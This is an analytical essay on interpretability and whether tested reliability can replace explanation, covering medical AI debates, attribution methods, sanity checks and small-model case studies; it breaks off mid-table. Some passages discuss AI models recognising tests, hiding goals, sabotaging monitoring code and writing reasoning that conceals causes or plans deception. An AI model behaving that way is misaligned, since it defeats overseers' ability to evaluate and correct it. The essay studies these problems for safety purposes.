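Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as preventing models from recognising tests. The team then chooses a proxy task, a smaller problem that researchers can study today and score objectively. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned model and predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or fitting a probe, and use more complicated ones only when these fail.

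Nanda's team still explores questions out of curiosity, but it aims to do so for about two weeks and then look for a task that would show whether it has found something true and useful. If it can't find one, it tries another approach or another question. Nanda thinks researchers easily fool themselves without such checks. That worry seems reasonable, since a feature can look convincing to the person who named it.

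Interpretability could also help explain a model's suspicious actions after the fact. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, either as sabotage or because it might have been confused. He thinks a developer won't respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. AISI faced a similar question about Mythos 5, and its researchers had only indirect support for their answer.

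This approach is limited because a proxy task may not resemble the problem it stands for. Probes that detect when today's models lie on request might fail on a later model that has learned to deceive in some other way. The team can choose better tasks as models improve, but it can't test its methods on models that don't exist yet.

### How far apart the two camps are

Nanda doesn't expect anyone to understand advanced models deeply and reliably. In his notes to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of interpretability research is "probably dead". Researchers who still pursue that version can reply that a few years of slow progress don't prove it impossible. Their case would be stronger if a 2026 claim that most neurons are readable held for frontier models.

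Amodei's scan doesn't require full understanding, however. A doctor can find a tumour on an MRI without knowing how the brain produces thought, and a scan might find most deceptive models even if researchers didn't understand most of each network. Nanda's team works on tools that could form part of such a scan. Neither man thinks interpretability can make AI safe by itself. Anthropic's researchers have moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Anthropic writes that its early work focused on mapping the internal mechanisms of models, and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to learn why they behave as they do.

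The remaining disagreement is largely about how much assurance developers can get. Someone who had fully reverse-engineered a model could, in principle, rule out deception. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda instead favours a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. How much they add depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If three checks each independently miss 30% of deceptive models, together they miss 0.3³, or about 3%. If all three miss the same models, they still miss 30%. A model that was good at deceiving people might well get past several checks at once.

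So far the evidence favours the pragmatic approach to present-day problems. Comparing a pair of prompts by subtracting one list of numbers from another did more to rescue the tests of Sonnet 4.5 than years of work on complete explanations. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had already found that the model recognised tests. If the problem had been an aim that nobody suspected, they would have had no pair of prompts to compare.

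## Why others hold that tested reliability is enough

Developers who can't interpret a model still have to decide whether to use it, as doctors have long had to do with drugs they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is right to care more about whether a treatment works than why, and that it should judge machine learning by the same standard.

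### Trials before theories

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand, and the explanation is good evidence that it will. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

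These examples concern theories about the body, whereas an explanation of a model is a claim about a computation. They give good reason not to accept a prediction just because the reasons given for it sound medically plausible, but weaker reason to avoid looking inside a model for mistakes.

London also objects to giving up accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his warning that without assurance of offsetting benefits, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have cancer, and a black box would detect 950 of them and a readable model 920. Choosing the readable model would mean missing 30 more cancers. Rudin would answer that the gap in accuracy is often close to zero, and in those cases this argument gives the hospital no reason to prefer the black box.

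Hatherley and his co-authors reply that a preference for black boxes could be lethal too, because doctors may ignore advice they can't understand. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. If they follow a black box in half of their cases, and it is right 95% of the time, they will be right in 90% of cases overall. If they follow an interpretable model in nine cases out of ten, and it is right 92% of the time, they will be right in about 91%. This is a good objection to choosing a model by its accuracy score. It is weaker against London, who wants trials that compare a model with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. The results of such trials would reflect the cases in which doctors ignored the model.

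His standard is demanding in other ways. Developers would have to name the specific task a model is for, much as a drug's label names the conditions it treats, test the model on data from varied settings, and keep checking it in use. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the US Food and Drug Administration already classes machine learning models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines.

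### What interpretability is for

Maya Krishnan makes an objection that applies beyond medicine in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people often want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can pursue that purpose in other ways. She writes that treating the lack of an interpretation as the problem "artificially constrains the solution space". A hospital worried about discrimination, for example, could compare how often its model misses a disease in men and in women, and retrain the model if the rates differ.

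She also doubts that explaining how a network works would justify its output. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), which summarizes her paper, quotes her comparing this to a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The comparison fits a list of activations better than it fits a rule such as "asthma lowers the risk of death", which doctors can assess.

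Krishnan's approach works best when people can say what they want and check whether they have it, and less well when they want the reasons themselves, as Vredenburgh's job applicants do. *“Just” accuracy?* makes a related point in reply to London, arguing that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. However, Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current explanations often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements such as blame. If they are right, someone who is owed reasons may have a valid objection to using a black box at all, which adding an explanation won't answer. Krishnan says her paper doesn't make "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

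### Explaining a single prediction

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a narrower objection in 2021. They accept that post-hoc explanations can help developers build fair and reliable systems, but warn against using them to justify individual predictions to doctors, because they may give false reassurance. Holm (2023) sets out and answers this objection in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*.

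A heat map over a lung scan shows which area influenced the model but not which feature of that area mattered. Suppose the highlighted area contains both a shadow on the lung and the edge of a medical device. The doctor will probably assume the model responded to the shadow, because that is what she would look at. She may then trust the prediction more, although the map is equally consistent with the model having responded to the device. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather see rigorous testing across many different populations, to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups aren't disadvantaged.

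Holm thinks testing is not enough when doctors and patients make a decision together. He borrows an example in which a black box recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Much of the missing information is about the treatments, and the system could supply it by estimating her chances under each alternative. But she still couldn't tell whether the estimates overlooked something unusual about her case.

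### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without being able to follow its calculations. She needs good grounds to think the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, developers could compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether the results depend on a poor simplification in the model. Its history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts would also count.

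Durán and Jongsma add that a program built to explain a black box may be equally opaque. If doctors can't trust the black box without an explanation, it is unclear why they should trust the explanatory program without one. This problem doesn't arise for a short list of rules, which doesn't need a second program to explain it.

People who consider tested reliability enough don't think a reliable prediction settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

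Grote finds the account too vague to guide anyone. Its formal definition compares a reliable system with an unreliable one, so a model could apparently qualify by being slightly better than a poor predecessor. It is also unclear how much transparency its proponents want. They say that trust doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere they call it necessary for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, ask them to clear up this apparent conflict.

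In *Trust in AI*, Max Shen borrows the idea that trusting a model means relying on it to keep some contract, and argues that judging its trustworthiness therefore means predicting its behaviour. He thinks interpretability isn't necessary for this, because anyone who can run the model at will, on any input, can collect evidence about its behaviour directly. Nor does he think it is sufficient for complex systems, because people who understand how something works can still be wrong about what it will do. Programmers test code that they have read, and doctors want trials even of drugs whose mechanism they think they know.

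Shen allows that inspection may be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, so his title overstates the case by calling it necessary to run the model. He recognises that running the model is sufficient only in principle, since testing can take enormous effort. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers. A computer could run a model on all of them, but someone would still have to know the correct outputs. There are far too many possible photographs to test them all, so testers have to rely on samples.

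### What a clean record can establish

Statistics gives a limit on what testers can learn from a sample. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, testers need about 30 million tests without a failure. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 1 in 630.

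Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends partly on how often people use the model. At that rate, a model that reads 20 scans a day would fail about once every seven weeks, while one that answers a million questions a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. Independence is easy to overestimate. Suppose the 3,000 tests are scans of only 30 patients, with 100 scans each, and the model reads either all of a patient's scans correctly or none of them. The hospital then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

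A clean record also applies only to one version of a model. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. If developers retrain a model, the old tests do not directly support a bound for the new version.

### When use stops resembling the tests

Véliz and her co-authors imagine an algorithm that diagnoses the severity of cancer and has correctly learned that patients near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may still treat doubtful scans from that area as serious, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. Doctors would find this hard to notice because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery appears to have been treated successfully.

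This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers tested a model and those it meets in use. Grote gives a real example. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during its development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it couldn't grade. A small calculation shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose a model misreads 1% of well-lit photographs and 30% of dim ones. If 2% of the test photographs are dim, its error rate is

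0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1.6%.

In a clinic where 40% are dim, it is

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 30% = 12.6%.

The model is the same in both places, and its test result was correct for the photographs in the test.

Grote thinks this weakens London's comparison with drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant patient groups, its results often carry over to ordinary practice, though philosophers dispute how far, but a model may do worse at another hospital in the same city. London can reply that each hospital should test the model on its own patients and repeat the test as conditions change, which fits his call for continued checking. But a clinic with only 300 suitable cases can't show that the model's error rate is below 1 in 100, even if the model gets all of them right.

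Testing can also miss a fault that the test data share with the training data. Grote describes a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on clues such as text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. If the same clues appear in the test images, a model can pass thousands of tests without recognising the disease. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project survived testing in a similar way. London responds that the pneumonia model was trained on a different question from the one doctors were asking, and that developers should test a model on the decision it will inform. That is sound advice, but a trial in which the model influenced admissions might have exposed the fault only after asthmatics had been harmed.

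Tests on data from other institutions would catch many shared faults, since a model that reads the labels on X-rays would do worse at a hospital that labels them differently. Developers often skip such tests. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that only a few of the studies it covered had used external data from many healthcare institutions. London's argument does not justify relying on a black box that has passed only its developers' own tests. It is also hard to apply to AI models that can tell when they are being tested.

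### Rare and very costly failures

Some failures are so harmful that they matter even if they almost never happen. A failure that kills 1,000 people once in a million uses kills as many people, on average, as one that kills a single person once in 1,000 uses. But showing with 95% confidence that the rarer failure happens less often than that takes about 3 million tests without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for the more common one. Developers can run millions of tests in a simulation, but then the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the world, and they are often unsure of that.

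People who can read a model can sometimes avoid this problem. Anyone who reads the three rules for predicting arrest can see, without running a test, that they will never predict arrest for a 40-year-old with no prior offences. Shen points out that mathematical proofs can give similar guarantees about some black boxes. For instance, a network's design may ensure that the order of its inputs doesn't affect its output. Such proofs work only for properties that someone can define exactly, which excludes "does nothing disastrous".

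Nobody can yet read a large neural network completely enough to rule out rare failures either. The number of tests needed to establish a very low failure rate therefore shows that some safety claims lack support, but not that interpretability can provide it. Developers who need a failure rate below 1 in 10 million, and can neither run enough tests nor get a proof, may have to limit what the system can do or not use it for that purpose.

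### Explanations need testing too

Defenders of testing can raise the same objections against explanations, which may also be wrong. Shen calls this an additional trust problem, since the user must decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. A method that explains chest X-rays correctly in one hospital might fail in another. It would also take about 3,000 correct explanations in a row to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are false, and researchers would need an independent way to know which explanations were correct.

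Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which heat maps, a tool clinics already use for quality assurance, were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease on X-rays. The result doesn't show whether the maps misrepresented the models or correctly showed that the models relied on the wrong part of the image. Either way, doctors would be unwise to use them to find disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, treats accurate prediction, faithful explanation, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties and recommends evaluating each one.

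This reply is convincing against accepting an explanation in place of a test, but weaker against using explanations to decide what to test. Suppose a heat map suggests that a model is diagnosing Covid-19 from text in the corner of an X-ray. A researcher can cover the text and run the model again. If the diagnoses change, she has found a fault, even if the heat map is often wrong about other images. Shen gives interpretability much the same role. In one of his examples, an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, and anyone who knows this can predict that it will do badly on pictures of sauce without a spoon. He thinks such findings are especially useful as evidence of a model's limits, and that they can take less data than testing alone. Confirming that a model works well is harder, because even a long list of sensible things it has learned doesn't rule out a mistake elsewhere.

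### Where the position is strongest

The case for relying on tests is strongest when a model does one narrow job under stable conditions and people soon find out whether it was right. Sorting letters by postcode is a good example. The post office can collect millions of independent cases, a misread postcode usually causes only a delay, and complaints reveal many of the mistakes. A fixed model that grades eye photographs may also qualify if clinics control the lighting, specialists regularly check a sample of its results, and a trial has shown that patients benefit. Requiring an explanation for every grade would add little to patients' safety, and it could harm them if clinics had to use a less accurate model to provide one.

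The case for relying on testing alone is much weaker for a system that chooses which patients to treat, since a wrong refusal may never be discovered and patients may be owed reasons. It is also weak for a general-purpose language model, because users keep giving it tasks that nobody tested. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports that experts disagree about whether reverse-engineering such models is worthwhile, but doubts about that research don't make past tests more representative of what users will ask next.

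## Whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation that misdescribes a model is no use to a scientist who wants to know what the model has learned, and it can harm a borrower who acts on it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) share Rudin's doubt that a second model can explain a black box faithfully, meaning in a way that matches what the black box computes. But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about what it covers, and researchers can often check that part.

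### Testing by intervention

To test faithfulness, researchers work out what should happen after some change if the explanation is right, make the change, and compare. Suppose a lender says that its model ignores postcodes. An auditor can change the postcode on 200 applications and run the model again. If 30 decisions change, the explanation was wrong in 15% of the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea to explanations of any kind:

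error of an explanation = average, over a chosen set of questions, of the gap between the answer it implies and the model's actual answer.

The questions can be about inputs, as here, or about internal parts, as when OpenAI's researchers deleted the connections of their quotation-mark circuit. An explanation may do well on one set of questions and badly on another, so calling it faithful means little without specifying which questions are covered.

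### Two correct scores that disagree

A fire alarm has two smoke sensors. Each sensor gives 1 if it detects smoke and 0 if it doesn't, and the alarm computes f = max(x₁, x₂), so it sounds if either sensor gives 1. If both sensors detect smoke, how much does each contribute to the alarm's output, compared with a baseline of no smoke?

One method resets each sensor to 0 in turn and measures the change in output:

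- sensor 1: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0
- sensor 2: f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Another method computes Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If sensor 1 is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and sensor 2 then adds nothing. If sensor 2 is added first, the contributions are reversed. Each sensor's average contribution is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

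Both calculations follow their definitions, but they measure different things. An engineer can correctly conclude from the zeros that disconnecting either sensor alone won't silence the alarm. She would be wrong to conclude that neither sensor matters, since disconnecting both does silence it. The Shapley values divide the total change of 1 fairly between the sensors, but they don't imply that disconnecting one would halve the output.

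Scoring the sensors as a pair avoids the problem, because removing both changes the output by 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can succeed.

### Scores that can't predict the effect of a change

A positive score does not reliably mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a family of methods that includes SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input. These methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output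 and its average output on the baseline. They are also linear, meaning if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of recovery from the dose of one drug. The patient takes 40 mg and the baseline is 20 mg. Two versions of the model both predict a 30% chance at 20 mg and a 50% chance at 40 mg. In the first version, the chance keeps rising and reaches 55% at 45 mg. In the second, it peaks at 60% at 35 mg and falls to 40% at 45 mg. Since dose is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points in both versions. A doctor who raised the dose to 45 mg because the score was positive would increase the predicted chance of recovery in the first version but reduce it in the second.

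Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, it always contains such pairs. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed chance of detecting some behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not detecting it in a model that doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each.

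This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead people about networks in actual use. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then changed the feature to check. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

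The researchers propose changing the feature and running the model again, as many times as necessary. Suppose the output can't change faster than the inputs do, and someone wants a 90% chance of noticing whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs are enough for one feature. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they put the figure at roughly 20,000.

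### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a heat map can help people debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. As Leavitt and Morcos recount in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), many methods produced nearly identical maps even when every weight was random, or when the network had trained on shuffled labels. Many of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. People notice edges, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected what the network had learned.

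Only some methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients as it works back through the network, as one of them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond when the weights are randomised. With integrated gradients, for example, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the researchers randomised the last layer.

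*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map may highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. In the modified test, each picture contained two objects, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. This is reasonable evidence that such maps can show which part of a picture a network used, though not how it used that part.

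### Readable features in random networks

Tests on models with random weights have also exposed a weakness in the evidence for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe what each feature seemed to respond to, then use the description to judge whether highlighted words had activated it. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. When they replaced the input words with random noise, the scores fell to about chance.

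The descriptions of the random networks may well have been accurate. Features in those networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and "the word *because*" is a correct description of a feature that responds only to that word. But a high score doesn't prove that the autoencoder found something the network learned in training. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a difference the standard scores didn't reflect. The gap in scores was wider for smaller models. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't establish that autoencoders find anything of value in trained networks.

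*Dead Salmons* takes its title from a similar embarrassment in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used a standard analysis to find apparent responses in parts of its brain. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance results. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons with no real effect produce about 50 false discoveries.

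The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If a trained network beats all 100 random copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to linear probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. This is probably because words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, and random layers preserve some information about those words.

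A probe for the latitude and longitude of place names did better. In a small language model, the input word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on its random copies, so the trained layers had evidently learned to represent something about geography. But a successful probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes.

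### Many circuits for one network

Researchers test circuits with that kind of intervention, but several different circuits can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates such as AND and OR. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

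In a larger set of experiments, none of the networks had just one circuit with one interpretation. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

*Dead Salmons* gives a small example in which an input X is copied to two internal parts, A and B, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the output still equals X, so the explanation "A carries X to the output" passes the usual test. The explanations "B does" and "both do" also pass. Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B.

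Researchers can tell which explanation is right by switching parts on. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which can't happen if only B matters. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the explanation with both parts. In a large network, though, backup parts may take over only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. So researchers can't conclude that a part is unused just because nothing changes when they remove it.

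Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. On this view, a decomposition is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This reply is convincing when two explanations concern different levels or serve different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately held both constant. "Only A" and "only B" also fail by Williams and colleagues' own standard, because each gives a wrong prediction about an intervention. If an engineer believed "only A" and disabled A to stop an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour would continue.

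### What models write about their own reasoning

Researchers can also use interventions to test a language model's written reasoning. They can add a detail to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the answer changes. If the remark moves 40 answers out of 100 to C and the reasoning mentions it in only 10 of those cases, the other 30 explanations omit a cause of the answer. Another test is to insert a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

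*Dead Salmons* concludes from three studies published between 2023 and 2025 that a model's written reasoning is typically unfaithful to its computation. Two of those studies have more cautious titles, in which language models "don't always say what they think" and their reasoning "is not always faithful". The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the studies, but the AISI researchers who investigated Mythos 5 still had no way to verify what it wrote.

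An omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. If a model writes down a plan to deceive its users, its developers have good grounds to investigate, even if the text leaves out much of what happened inside the network. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence, because it may leave out the cause of a harmful action.

### Graded standards

In November 2026, Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed grading methods of interpretation on five tiers, which they call TRUST:

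1. The model predicts well, the explanation is faithful to it, and the content is relevant to the people who will use it.
2. Independent experts review the explanations, preferably without knowing which are real and which are controls.
3. The explanations stay stable under small changes and mean the same thing to different users.
4. The method works across many datasets and tasks, ideally dozens.
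5. New experiments or interventions confirm what the explanations suggested.

They graded four methods, and none was "robust" on every tier. The best was the iterative random forest, which looks for combinations of features that recur in decision trees. It was robust on tiers 1, 3 and 5 and "partial" on the others. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it had suggested. The other three methods, which all involve language models, were only partial on tier 1. Yu helped develop all four methods, so the grades would be more convincing if outsiders repeated the grading.

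The higher tiers require stronger outside evidence, but that evidence doesn't always show that an explanation is faithful to the model. One of the four methods, generative causal testing, uses a model that predicts brain activity to produce short descriptions of what each brain region responds to. It is robust on tier 5 because researchers can write stories designed to activate a region and check the result in a scanner. It is only partial on tier 1 because the language model that writes the descriptions may oversimplify or invent things. A scan that confirms a description is good evidence about the brain, even if the description misrepresents the model. That may be enough for a neuroscientist, but a borrower contesting a refusal needs to know what the model did with her data.

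### Which explanations survive

Inherently interpretable models avoid most of these problems. If the model is a short list of rules, the rule a court quotes to explain a prediction is the rule that produced it.

For a black box, the most reliable explanations are counterfactuals and other narrow claims about the effect of a specified change, because anyone who can run the model can check them. Claims about the model's internal mechanisms can also be reliable if researchers switch parts of the model on as well as off, compare the results with those from randomised networks, and report any rival explanation that passes the same tests. Even then, the evidence covers only the kinds of input they tested.

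Attribution scores, heat maps, feature descriptions and written reasoning are less reliable as accounts of why a model gave an answer, but researchers can still use them to get ideas for what to test. *Dead Salmons* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical demands. The exemption wouldn't cover a lender that sent a rejected applicant her SHAP scores as the reasons for its decision. She also may not be able to learn from those scores what would have changed the result, as she could from a counterfactual explanation.

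## What has been shown on small models

Researchers can check an explanation most thoroughly when a network is small enough to run on every possible input. Much of the clearest evidence that interpretation can help people understand, improve or trust a model therefore comes from networks far smaller than commercial ones.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

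Nobody told the network how to add, and it learned a method based on trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, where adding 1 moves k/113 of the way round for some whole number k, called the frequency. The number a therefore sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then finds the position of the sum with two textbook identities:

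cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score,

score of c = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies,

and chooses the answer with the highest score.

For 60 + 70 and c = 17, the bracket is 130 − 17 = 113. Multiplying by w gives 2πk, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. The main network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 18 scores about −2. A single frequency would separate the answers less well. With k = 14 alone, 17 scores 1 and 25 scores 0.998, but with all five frequencies 25 scores only 1.4.

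Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's computation and measuring its loss, which is lower when the network does better. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed from the neurons' activations the ten patterns that the explanation relies on, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. These results are strong evidence because the explanation correctly predicted which deletions would hurt and which wouldn't.

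The explanation also accounted for grokking, a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new data. This network soon got every training pair right but failed on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100%. Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how well earlier versions performed using only those frequencies. The new method had started to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs began to rise. Accuracy jumped only as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

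*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues didn't show how the neurons, which only add up weighted inputs and set negative totals to zero, produce the trigonometric terms that the method needs. Their analysis also took a lot of manual effort, on a task whose mathematics people already understood. But the method isn't unique to one network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in a model that adds numbers shown as images, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) mentions reports of them in large language models doing arithmetic.

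### A formula that did better than its network

Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a network to do this with 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe. One part of the network computes a "message", a list of numbers, for each nearby halo, and another part turns the sum of the messages into a prediction. A penalty during training favored simpler messages, and only one number in each message ended up carrying information.

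The researchers then used a program that tries out combinations of mathematical operations and keeps those that are short and accurate. It looked for a formula to replace each part of the network separately, which makes the search far easier. If there are a billion candidates for each part, searching for both at once means considering a billion billion pairs. The result was

excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃ × mass of the halo),

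where e is a sum over the neighbouring halos, with heavier and closer neighbours counting for more, and each C is a constant fitted to the data. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

To see how the formula would do on unfamiliar data, Cranmer and colleagues hid the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. They fitted its constants without using the hidden halos, and then compared the average errors:

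| | Halos used in training | Hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
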